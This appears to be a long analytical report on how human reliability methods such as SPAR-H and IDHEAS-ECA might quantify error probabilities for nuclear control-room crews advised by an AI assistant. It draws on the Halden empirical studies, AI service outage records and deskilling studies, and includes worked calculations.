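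Under SPAR-H's training factor, a veteran crew in its first months with an assistant could be rated "low". That level means less than six months of relevant experience or training, and it multiplies the human error probability (HEP) for diagnosis by 10. Whaley and colleagues say that six months isn't a firm rule and that good training can offset short experience, so one analyst could rate the crew "low" and get an HEP of 0.29, while another could defend an ordinary rating and get 0.04.

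### Double counting

Each added factor makes it easier to count one cause more than once. Whaley and colleagues give the example of a complicated action that takes a long time. An analyst may mark down both complexity and available time, although the shortage of time is only a side effect of the complexity. They tell the analyst to find the factor that drives performance and leave the side effects at their ordinary level. Two factors can both count if each affects performance independently.

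An assistant that gives slow, muddled replies could set off the same chain. The analyst rates the interface as poor (10), calls the task highly complex because the crew has to untangle the replies (5), and then finds the time barely adequate (10). With high stress (2), the corrected HEP is 10 / 10.99 = 0.91. If the analyst stops at the interface, it is 0.29.

The proposed factors also overlap with each other. When a crew reads a confident answer that agrees with its own diagnosis and is backed by a passage that seems to fit, the three features create a single impression that the answer looks right. If the analyst gives each feature a multiplier of 3, one alone raises the HEP from 0.04 to 0.11, and all three together raise it to 0.52.

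Some factors that do not seem to be about AI also overlap with assistants' advice. SPAR-H's fitness-for-duty factor covers illness and fatigue, but also inappropriate overconfidence, which carries a multiplier of 5. An assistant that agrees with the crew may produce that overconfidence. Its agreement could also lead an analyst to set the human error probability (HEP) too low. The complexity factor has a level called "obvious diagnosis", with a multiplier of 0.1, for cases where validating or convergent information makes the problem hard to misread. An analyst who treated the assistant's agreement as convergent information would cut the diagnosis HEP from 0.04 to 0.002, though the assistant may only be echoing the crew. The guidance rules this out for the masked tube rupture, because the level applies only to a single event with clear indications that the crew has met before, at least in training.

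How the factors influence one another is partly an open question. *Analysis of Causal Relationships in Performance Shaping Factors* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies it for nuclear plants using Pearson correlation and DEMATEL, a procedure that turns judgements about how strongly each factor influences the others into a map of causes and effects. According to The Risk Institute (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh presented a method at a risk conference in July 2026 that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability attached to each link. The dependencies it models include those that arise when two human actions share a performance-influencing factor.

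The same idea would apply to a crew and its assistant. In an invented example, one rupture in ten is masked. The crew is wrong in 30% of masked cases and the assistant in 50%, while in plain cases they are wrong 1% and 3% of the time. Over all ruptures, the crew errs in 3.9% of cases and the assistant in 7.7%. An analyst who assumed their errors were independent would expect both to be wrong in 0.3% of ruptures. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 1.5%, five times as high, because the same missing reading misleads both. An analyst can't capture this with a multiplier on the crew's HEP without knowing how often ruptures are masked.

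### Multiply or add

Whatever factors an analyst settles on, the method has to combine them. SPAR-H multiplies. IDHEAS-ECA does something more elaborate:

$$\text{HEP} = \left[1 - \prod_i (1 - B_i)\right] \times \left[1 + \sum_j (W_j - 1)\right] \times \frac{1}{Re}$$

The *B<sub>i</sub>* are the base HEPs for scenario familiarity, information and task complexity, and the first bracket gives the chance that at least one of them causes a failure. The *W<sub>j</sub>* are weights for up to 17 other factors. Each weight adds the amount by which it exceeds 1, so weights of 5 and 3 give 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, whereas multiplying them would give 15. *Re* allows for the crew's chance to recover.

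The NRC asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory whether this form has a sound basis. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) draws on a literature review and interviews with eight people who had developed or studied the main methods. None of the methods reviewed splits its factors into base and weight as IDHEAS-ECA does. Most multiply the factors' effects, and the developers generally said they did so by historical convention, without a strong mathematical reason. Experiments that combined two conditions, such as heat and noise, mostly found that the effects add, and very rarely found a combined effect larger than the sum.

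Adding the factors' effects can also produce a human error probability above 1. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the IDHEAS-ECA formula, which adds them, this happened in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on which mental function failed.

The tube rupture shows how much the rule for combining multipliers affects the results. In the table below, the middle column repeats SPAR-H's results, and the last column applies the adding rule to the same multipliers. The last column uses only IDHEAS-ECA's arithmetic, because the full method would treat complexity as a base factor.

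| Assistant's rating under the interface factor | HEP if factors multiply | HEP if factors add |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (1) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Good (0.5) | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| Poor (10) | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Misleading (50) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Adding the factors also limits how much double counting inflates the human error probability (HEP). With three overlapping factors of 3, adding gives an HEP of 0.09 and multiplying gives 0.52.

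Baweja and colleagues suggest that adding the factors is appropriate if they are independent and that multiplying them may be appropriate if they interact. All but one of the method developers believed that the factors interact, although nearly all their methods treat them as independent. Multiplication allows for only one kind of interaction, in which each factor scales the effect of every other, and an assistant's features may well interact in some other way. For example, a crew can't get reassurance from a citation it never opens, and a hedge may have little effect once the assistant has agreed with the crew.

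One of the developers proposed experiments on three factors at a time. For an assistant, the three might be a citation that seems to fit, agreement with the crew and confident wording. Each could be present or absent, which makes eight versions of the same wrong answer. Splitting the 14 crews of the Halden study among them would leave fewer than two crews per version. Each crew could see several versions in different scenarios, but a crew that has caught one wrong answer will read the next answer more carefully.

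## Can a numerical error probability for open-ended advice mean anything?

Whether analysts add or multiply the factors, they get one probability, which goes into the plant's risk assessment alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves. Engineers get a pump's failure rate by counting failures of similar pumps. Nobody has yet counted how often crews fail after consulting an assistant, so it is debatable whether a probability for such failures means anything.

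### Why a blank counts as zero

Bye expects nuclear plants to keep relying on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to establish how safe they are, whatever technology they contain. He starts from the three questions that define risk for the NRC: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For example, an assistant could name the wrong generator. If the analyst declines to estimate how likely that is, the PRA treats its likelihood as zero, because the model adds up only the frequencies of the scenarios it contains.

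Suppose that wrong advice makes 2% of crews give up a correct diagnosis of the ruptured tube. With one rupture in 200 years, this would happen 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 times a year, compared with 0.0002 for crews that misdiagnose the rupture unaided. If the 2% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, abandoning a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice is between a twentieth and five times as frequent as unaided misdiagnosis. This estimate is poor, but it is enough to justify a simulator study.

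### Objections to a number

An error rate is the share of cases, such as pump starts or mammograms, that go wrong. For an assistant, the cases would be the questions operators ask, but nobody has a list of those questions or knows how often each would come up. The score depends on that mix. An assistant that is right on 99% of routine questions and 49% of unusual ones scores 94% on a test where nine in ten questions are routine, but 74% on a test with equal numbers of each. Both scores would overstate its reliability for the crew in the masked tube rupture, whose question is unusual.

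An HEP can be meaningful for open-ended advice in some cases, because it applies to a defined failure in a defined scenario rather than to a question. If crews face the masked rupture in a simulator and can ask the assistant whatever they like, their questions are a sample of the ones that matter, and the analyst only has to count how many crews fail to isolate the generator. This works for scenarios already in the model. It doesn't help with an error of commission that puts the plant in a state the model has no branch for, or with the questions a maintenance technician asks on an ordinary day.

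The task also changes with each exchange, because the assistant's reply affects what the crew asks next. If each reply could send the conversation in one of three directions, there would be 81 possible paths after four exchanges, and few crews in a simulator study would take the same one. An analyst who rates complexity and stress before the event starts is rating a task whose later steps aren't yet determined. Counting outcomes avoids this problem too, but it gives only an average over the paths that the crews in the study happened to take.

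The third objection is the lack of data. The gap in nuclear evidence that Hildebrandt's *Report 5* noted in April 2026 seems to remain. Lee and colleagues tested the agent in a reactor simulator, but not a crew using it. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* describes a test in which GPT-4o correctly flagged faulty data, such as negative flow rates, but the test didn't cover what an operator does with the warning. Xiao and colleagues leave simulator campaigns with control-room crews to future work. In July 2026, Bye was still asking whether operators would trust an assistant when it is wrong and distrust it when it is right.

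### Working the four branches

The tree in *PSA Integration* branches on whether the advice is right and whether the operator follows it. Quantifying it requires an error rate for the assistant and the rate at which people accept its errors. Bye mentions that AI engineers may speak of 94% correct answers, which would give an error rate of 6%. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who were right gave up their answer in 35% of the cases in which CORA was wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.06 × 0.35 ≈ 0.02 as the probability that a crew with the right diagnosis abandons it after wrong advice from the assistant.

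The tree counts every override of wrong advice as a success, so the table has a fifth row for crews whose own diagnosis was also wrong. That row uses the crew that misdiagnoses a tube rupture 4% of the time, and the 36% rate at which the doctors who were themselves wrong rejected a right answer from CORA.

| Advice | Crew's response | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees with it or adopts it | Right diagnosis | 0.927 |
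| Right | Keeps its own wrong diagnosis | Failure | 0.013 |
| Wrong | Gives up its right diagnosis | Failure | 0.020 |
| Wrong | Keeps its right diagnosis | Right diagnosis | 0.037 |
| Wrong | Was wrong as well | Failure | 0.002 |

Before rounding, the three failures add up to 0.036. The crew fails 0.040 of the time without the assistant, so on these figures it barely helps. Even that small benefit depends on the 35%, which averages the 8% for doctors who saw no support in CORA's citations and the 65% for those who saw some:

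| Rate of giving up a right answer | Multiplied by the 6% error rate | Crew's HEP with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 35% | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| 65% | 0.039 | 0.053 |

If crews give up right answers at the lowest rate, the assistant halves their failures, and at the highest rate it increases them by a third. It stops helping once the rate exceeds 42%. Chanda and colleagues report a 95% interval of 22% to 49% for the average rate, so an analyst can't determine from their data whether the assistant would make this crew safer or less safe, even if operators behaved just like doctors.

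The calculation also assumes that the crew and the assistant make errors independently. *PSA Integration* puts the true dependence somewhere between none and complete, and existing HRA formulas provide no good way to estimate it.

### A doctor's rate is not a crew's rate

The doctors in the dermatology study worked alone on multiple-choice questions and were never told whether CORA was right. A control-room crew has several people, written procedures and instruments to check the advice against. The plant also continues to react after the crew has decided, so the crew can notice a wrong diagnosis when the level keeps rising in the generator they left open. These differences suggest that crews would give up fewer correct diagnoses than the doctors did.

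Other differences suggest the opposite. The crew is under time pressure, and in the masked rupture its instruments support the wrong diagnosis. The doctors had to judge every citation before deciding, a step a crew might skip. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that the doctors would judge the text, not its source's reputation. A plant's assistant would presumably name the plant's own procedure, which operators have trained to follow.

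These differences cannot be added up into a correction factor, so there is no basis for assuming that a borrowed rate is even roughly right for a crew. Chanda and colleagues also call their estimates of harmful reliance imprecise. The 0.02 is useful mainly for showing which measurements would change it most.

### One in a million

Bye argues that the 94% might do for some applications but not for nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. The 0.02 from the tree is 20,000 times too high, and the most favourable result, 0.005, is 5,000 times too high. Testing could hardly show that an assistant meets this requirement. Since *n* trials without an error give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, showing a rate of one in a million would take three million independent answers without an error.

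The comparison is fair for a system that controls the plant by itself, but less fair for advice, because the crew's own error probability of 0.04 is 40,000 times too high by the same standard. Plants reach very low accident frequencies because their design ensures that an accident requires several failures at once. In the worked example, a rupture that the crew misdiagnoses happens about 0.0002 times a year, and the frequency of core damage falls to one in a million a year only if the remaining barriers fail no more than once in 200 such events. An assistant can have an error probability far above one in a million and still be acceptable, provided that its errors don't also disable those barriers.

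Bye's argument is strongest against giving a language model a safety function. He thinks a language model can in principle never be trusted completely, while other machine-learning software is easier to validate because it can to some extent be shown to give the same output for the same input.

### How earlier predictions compared with real crews

Doubts about HRA's numbers are older than language models. The Halden comparison described in the first section was the first major attempt to check those numbers against the performance of licensed crews, and the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) gives its overall results. Thirteen teams produced 14 analyses covering 15 human failure events, some in tube ruptures and others in a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators. The teams made their predictions without knowing how the crews had done, and Halden staff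 analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions.

All 14 crews identified and isolated the ruptured generator in time when the rupture was straightforward, but seven of them failed to when it was masked. Many of the predicted failure probabilities for the masked event were too low. Although every analysis team had the same detailed description of the scenario, their predictions for a typical tube-rupture event differed by a factor of about 100, even with the highest and lowest excluded.

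The NRC traces the low predictions to two habits. Some analysts left out diagnosis. One team, using a simplified method called ASEP, assumed that once a crew had entered the emergency procedures, it would diagnose the event correctly. Other analysts listed the right difficulties in their written analysis but didn't raise their error estimates to account for them. Critics of numerical estimates risk repeating the first habit with assistants, since leaving a failure out of the model made the estimate too low.

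The crews' failure rate on the masked rupture was 0.5, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. SPAR-H gave a failure probability of 0.04 if the interface was rated ordinary and 0.67 if it was rated misleading. The method could therefore give a reasonable estimate, but only if the analyst had already recognised what would mislead the crew.

The predictions were better at ranking events by difficulty. Taken together, they put the four hardest tube-rupture events in the right order, although individual teams' predictions often did not. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low.

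For the loss of feedwater, the predictions erred in the other direction. In the complex scenario, two of the three water-level indications for the steam generators had failed, and seven of the ten crews analysed started the backup cooling too late to prevent the generators from drying out. All seven still started it in time to protect the core. Most of the teams making predictions had predicted a much higher chance of failing to protect the core, because they used formulas in which a crew that fails once is likely to fail again. The NRC concludes that analysts should pay more attention to the new information a crew receives as the event develops and less to fixed features such as whether the same crew is acting. A crew that has accepted an assistant's wrong advice may recover in the same way if the new information comes from the plant rather than the assistant.

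Simulator counts are a weak check on low probabilities. If none of the 14 crews fails, the NRC's statistical method gives a mean failure probability of 0.03 and a 90% interval from 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions that differ by a factor of 1,000 can all be consistent with that result.

The Halden study could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because most methods had only one team. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) had several teams apply each method to crews at an American plant's simulator. They found significant agreement with the Halden results and identified which parts of a method analysts applied differently. Analysts would probably also differ in how they rate an assistant, since the methods give no guidance on it.

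### Bounding the error and giving no credit

If an analyst can't estimate a realistic error probability, they can use a deliberately pessimistic one. *PSA Integration* recommends this as a first screening. The analyst assumes that the assistant is unreliable and that operators are prone to automation bias, then checks whether the assistant still has a net benefit.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as pessimistic. A worst-case crew follows all the wrong advice and ignores all the right advice, which gives an HEP of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.06 = 0.098. A crew that accepts everything the assistant tells it has a lower HEP, equal to the assistant's error rate of 0.06, because it also benefits from every right answer. No assistant could pass a screening that assumed the worst-case crew, because its right answers would never count. The NRC found that no method was consistently pessimistic, so it doubts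 that any of them suits a conservative bounding analysis.

The analyst could instead give the assistant no credit and keep the crew's HEP at 0.04. This is cautious only if the assistant can't do any harm. A stricter version gives no credit for right answers but charges the assistant for wrong ones. With the doctors' average rate, that raises the HEP to 0.060. The same tube rupture then has five possible entries in the PRA:

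| Treatment of the assistant | HEP |
|---|---|
| Five-row calculation with the doctors' average rates | 0.036 |
| No credit and no harm | 0.040 |
| Crew always accepts the assistant's answer | 0.060 |
| No credit for help, harm at the doctors' average rate | 0.060 |
| No credit for help, crew accepts every wrong answer | 0.098 |

These differ by less than a factor of three, compared with a factor of 100 between the analyses in the Halden study. But all of them except the second depend on the 6% error rate, and the assistant may be wrong far more often on a masked rupture. If it were always wrong on masked ruptures, the crew that accepts every answer would always fail.

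Both approaches can also keep out an assistant that would help. Half the crews failed the masked rupture without an assistant, so an assistant that was right 70% of the time might prevent accidents. An analysis that gives it no credit would not show this.

### Relying on conventional systems

Bye would base the safety claim on traditional systems wherever they work in parallel with the AI. His example is a machine-learning controller that controls the level in a chemical tank. Engineers can limit its inputs and outputs, test it within those limits, and install a separate safety system that shuts the process down if the controller fails.

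Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*, argue that an AI controlling a hazardous system does not necessarily have to be safe itself, as long as people use it safely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticize the shift in attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI", and want engineers to apply established principles for dependable systems to the whole installation.

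Relying on conventional systems to make an assistant's errors tolerable is probably the best option where an independent system can act without the crew. In the tube-rupture example, the PRA relies on the crew to isolate the generator, so the safeguard is the same crew that the assistant advises. Operators can also override automatic systems, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when it cut back the emergency water supply. An assistant that recommended something similar would defeat the safeguard meant to make its errors tolerable. To rely on conventional systems, a plant would have to show that the assistant's advice can't lead the crew to switch them off.

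### A testable set of questions

Confinement, in Bye's sense, could also apply to the assistant. If the plant accepts only a fixed list of questions, engineers can test every one, and the objection about an undefined population no longer applies. Boring and colleagues allow for lighter testing when a small model has a narrow use that doesn't affect safety, and more complete testing where it does. They also warn that no amount of testing makes up for a poor understanding of the work the assistant supports.

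The testing is laborious but possible. Asking 200 questions in five wordings each, with 300 runs per wording to bound its error rate at about 1%, would produce 300,000 answers. Grading them at a minute each would take 5,000 hours. Software could do most of the grading if the answers had a standard form. Even then, a 1% bound would not measure how crews respond to the remaining errors.

The larger drawback is that the assistant can't help with a question nobody anticipated. A list drawn from known accidents would include a steam line break and a tube rupture, but perhaps not both together with failed radiation monitors. A crew facing that combination could pick the question about the steam line break and get a correct, thoroughly tested answer to the wrong problem. Bye also asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, but leaves the question open.

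### Searching for the situations that mislead

An analyst can start with a qualitative search, without estimating an error probability at first. Hildebrandt recommends ATHEANA for this step. The analyst would search the tube rupture scenario for combinations of conditions, such as failed radiation monitors, a question that already mentions a steam line break, and a genuine procedure that fits the assistant's answer. Each combination suggests a remedy, such as a display that shows the levels in all the generators next to every diagnosis.

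The Halden results give some support to this approach. Methods that looked for the ways a crew could fail, such as ATHEANA, produced fuller accounts of the scenarios than methods based on performance shaping factors, and those accounts often matched what crews later did. The accounts were also more useful for reducing errors. But these methods' HEPs were not necessarily closer to the crews' results, and other analysts could not easily trace how the experts derived them from the accounts.

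The search also depends on the imagination of the people doing it, and it doesn't rank what it finds, so a plant with 20 misleading situations wouldn't know which to fix first. To decide whether the assistant makes the plant safer overall, a regulator would still need to know how often each situation occurs and how often crews fail in it. If the analyst only lists the situations, the PRA again leaves out the assistant.

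## How well do operators perform when the assistant is unavailable or degraded?

The error probabilities so far assume that the crew gets an answer from a working assistant. Sometimes the crew will get no answer, a late one, or one that the assistant wrote without the plant's documents. The crew's performance then depends partly on how much of its own skill it has kept after years of consulting the assistant.

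### Three ways to lose an assistant

A visible outage is the simplest case. The operator sees an error message or a blank panel, knows that no advice is coming and opens the written procedure. The crew loses a few seconds, and its human error probability (HEP) is the same as that of a crew working without an assistant.

A slow or partial service can waste more time than a complete outage, because the crew can't tell when to give up. Digital Trends' *Anthropic's Claude is having a major breakdown today* describes an incident in which requests to the Claude assistant failed intermittently, so trying again sometimes worked. Most existing chats then came back, but many users still couldn't sign in, start a new chat or upload a file. If each attempt takes a minute and succeeds 30% of the time, one crew in six (0.7<sup>5</sup>) would still have no answer after five minutes, a third of the 15 minutes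 to spare in the earlier tube-rupture table. Those minutes raise P<sub>t</sub>, the probability of acting too late.

In the third state, the assistant still answers but has lost its documents or its live data. If the document search fails and the software doesn't stop the request, the model answers from its general training. The crew then reads a fluent account of how plants usually isolate a steam generator, perhaps with another plant's valve sequence. If the sensor link freezes instead, the model may report a ten-minute-old water level as current.

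Failures are hardest to notice when the assistant keeps answering without its documents, because the screen may look normal. The only clue may be a missing citation or an old time stamp, and readers in Park and colleagues' experiment were much worse at spotting missing content than contradictions. Automatic monitoring can miss the problem too. According to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down Today?*, the monitoring service UptimeRobot checks ChatGPT's servers every five minutes for slow responses and error codes, and an assistant that answers promptly without its documents would pass that check.

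Hospitals have had a similar problem with older software. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that was already in clinical use when an outside evaluation gave it a score of only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed.

The nearest example involving a language model is from November 2026. Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026) reports that a fault in Microsoft 365, where many companies keep their documents, affected Claude's connection to it. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists errors in the same connection a day earlier. Neither source reports whether users saw an error message or got answers written without their files.

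### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 incidents and 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime in the 12 months to 3 September 2026. By that count, ChatGPT was available about 99.7% of the time, and the average incident lasted about an hour. These figures are rough because the tracker relies heavily on user reports. Its page for the company, *Is OpenAI down?*, lists only four incidents and under three hours of downtime over nearly the same period.

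The service provider may also be slow to confirm a failure. On 20 August 2026, a ChatGPT outage lasted 24 minutes, and OpenAI acknowledged it 39 minutes after the first reports. A crew with half an hour to isolate a steam generator can't wait that long for confirmation.

Some incidents last much longer than the average. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records elevated errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes, though only some users reported problems. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records errors from several Claude models for 1 hour and 18 minutes. That incident also affected the API that other companies' software uses to reach Claude, so a vendor's assistant built on Claude could have failed too.

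Partial failures are also common. Geo News' *ChatGPT down for thousands of users worldwide* (2026) lists 12 components affected by the outage of 20 April 2026, including search, file uploads and connections to other applications. A similar fault in the document search alone could produce the third state.

A backup provider may not help if it depends on the same network company as the main one. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide.

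All these records concern public services. A plant that runs a model on its own servers would have a different failure record and more parts that could fail. Suppose the model is available 99.7% of the time, the document search 99.5% and the sensor link 99%, and that they fail independently. All three would work together 98.2% of the time. If the software reports only the loss of the model, the crew would have a reported outage 0.3% of the time and an unreported fault about 1.5% of the time.

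### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people may do badly when automation fails. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automatic system can't cope. Operators therefore take over mostly when something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than routine work.

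Automation removes the practice that maintains operators' skills. Physical skills deteriorate without use. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn to devise new strategies by trying them on the real process and seeing the results. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

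The most reliable automation may require the most operator training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned through years of manual work, which the next generation will not have done. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to recover.

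Crews would lose practice in diagnosis, because they would still operate the valves themselves. In the SPAR-H example, diagnosis accounted for nearly all the risk. Some evidence from aviation suggests that cognitive skills are more fragile than motor skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites work by Casner and Schooler in which pilots who were used to automation kept their motor skills but lost some of their cognitive ones.

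Bainbridge's argument may apply less to control-room crews than to clinicians and maintenance technicians. Crews almost never see a real ruptured tube, so they practise diagnosing one in a simulator, and the plant can run those sessions without the assistant. Clinicians and technicians diagnose real problems every day. If the assistant does this for them, they lose most of their practice, and there may be no simulator programme to replace it.

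### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known field evidence concerns image-analysis software rather than language models. The software marks suspicious spots on colonoscopy video to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

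The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many patients had an adenoma. If, hypothetically, 40% of each group did, the doctors missed 29% of those patients before and 44% after, about 1.5 times the earlier rate.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises several objections raised by critics. One is that the two groups of patients differed, but this probably doesn't explain the drop in the detection rate. The later group was a little younger, which would lower the rate, but it also contained more men, which would raise it, and the result held after adjustment for both. Another is that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. This objection is weak, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about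 the same proportion as the detection rate. The lack of a significant fall in advanced adenomas is a stronger objection, although there were only about 50 of them before and 40 after.

More seriously, the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this could have a large effect on detection. If the doctors had started to hurry on days without the software, their skill might be intact, and a minimum inspection time might restore the old detection rate.

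A Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of similar software. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
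|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with no change, but also with a fall of nearly a quarter in the odds. The software hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after the removal, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

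The Norwegian doctors had each used the software in an average of 134 examinations. The Polish doctors averaged 39, not counting the first 100 examinations at each centre. If exposure alone caused the loss, the Norwegian doctors should have shown more of it. Together, the studies suggest that a large loss of skill after a few months is unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one.

The doctors in both studies were doing their own jobs, and most were experienced, so they are a better guide to licensed operators than students are. But they were searching a video for spots, which is close to what IDHEAS-ECA calls detection, while a crew that consults an assistant usually wants help with understanding. A doctor may also do hundreds of colonoscopies a year, whereas a crew may never see a real tube rupture.

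### Taking a language model away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems, some with a GPT-5-based assistant that had the solution to each problem. After 11 or 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

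In the first experiment, the people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could carry weak participants past that test. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 points:

| Second experiment | Solved alone | Skipped |
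|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 77% | 7% |
| Had the assistant | 71% | 10% |
| – used it mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| – used it for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| – said they did not use it | 89% | 7% |

The failure rates were 29% and 23%, a ratio of about 1.3. People chose how to use the assistant, so the last three rows don't prove that asking for hints protects anyone. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse alone after using the assistant.

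These experiments are good evidence that a short period of help can worsen performance immediately afterwards, but weak evidence about operators. The participants used the assistant for about ten minutes, their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and they could skip problems without penalty, which a crew facing a ruptured tube can't do. The experiments may resemble a control room in that the assistant is withdrawn suddenly, leaving people to restart their own thinking midway through a task.

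Other trials involved skills that people were still learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 novice software engineers, where those with an AI assistant ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those without one. Debugging is a kind of fault diagnosis, so the finding is relevant to trainee technicians. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't establish a lasting loss of skill, and cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that detected no loss after assistance.

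*The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), the randomised trial with the longest gap before testing people without the assistant, gave 64 junior eye doctors two weeks to build software that identifies cataracts. With ChatGPT-3.5, 87.5% completed the project, compared with 25% without it. Two weeks later, 41.2% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project without a language model. The rest hadn't necessarily lost any skill, because most of them probably couldn't have done such a project before the trial. They resemble Bainbridge's second generation of operators, who can do a job only while the automation works. A plant that trained new operators with an assistant from their first day could end up with crews who have the same limitation.

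People may also respond to an outage by waiting. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without language models. Some postponed tasks until they could use a model again, and some hesitated to ask colleagues for fear of burdening them. Several underestimated how long the work would take. The study relied on diaries and interviews and didn't measure errors. Operators work in teams and must act when an alarm sounds, so they are less likely to postpone a task, but a crew could easily misjudge how long a diagnosis takes without the assistant.

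### Availability on the day of the accident

The simplest way to put an outage into an HEP is to weight the assisted and unassisted values by *A*, the probability that the assistant is working when the crew needs it:

$$\text{HEP} = A \times H_{\text{assisted}} + (1 - A) \times H_{\text{alone}}$$

In an invented example, a crew has an error probability of 0.02 with a working assistant and 0.08 alone after long reliance on it. If the assistant is available 99% of the time, the overall error probability is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.08 ≈ 0.021. The outages add so little that an analyst might reasonably ignore them.

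The 99% figure is an average over a mostly uneventful year, but the HEP depends on availability during the accident. If the accident itself cuts availability to 80%, the total is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.032, about 50% higher than at 99%. A storm that cuts a plant's outside power may also bring down its network connection, leaving operators unable to reach an assistant in a distant data centre even if it is working. If the assistant runs on servers at the plant, those servers may not be connected to the emergency generators that power the safety equipment.

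In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, so the same event caused both the emergency and the loss of automation. Stein (2026) recounts in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that the crew's response was inconsistent with the manual recovery the situation required, but warns against attributing the accident to automation bias alone.

A risk assessment already treats each starting event separately, so an analyst can set the assistant's availability for each one. The table also includes the silent fault. If losing its documents makes the assistant wrong half the time, and the crew alone would misdiagnose the event 8% of the time, the clinicians' rates used earlier give an HEP of 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.23 + 0.92 × 0.5 × 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.18.

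| Situation | Working | Visibly out | Answering without documents | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average day | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.021 |
| Accident that cuts availability | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.032 |
| The same accident, with half the failures silent | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.042 |
| Plant with no power or network for the assistant | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.080 |

In the last row, using the yearly average would understate the HEP by a factor of nearly four. The HEP in that row is twice the 0.04 of the crew that had never used an assistant, so the plant is worse off than before it bought one. If all outages are visible, the plant does as well with the assistant as without it when the assistant is available two thirds of the time.

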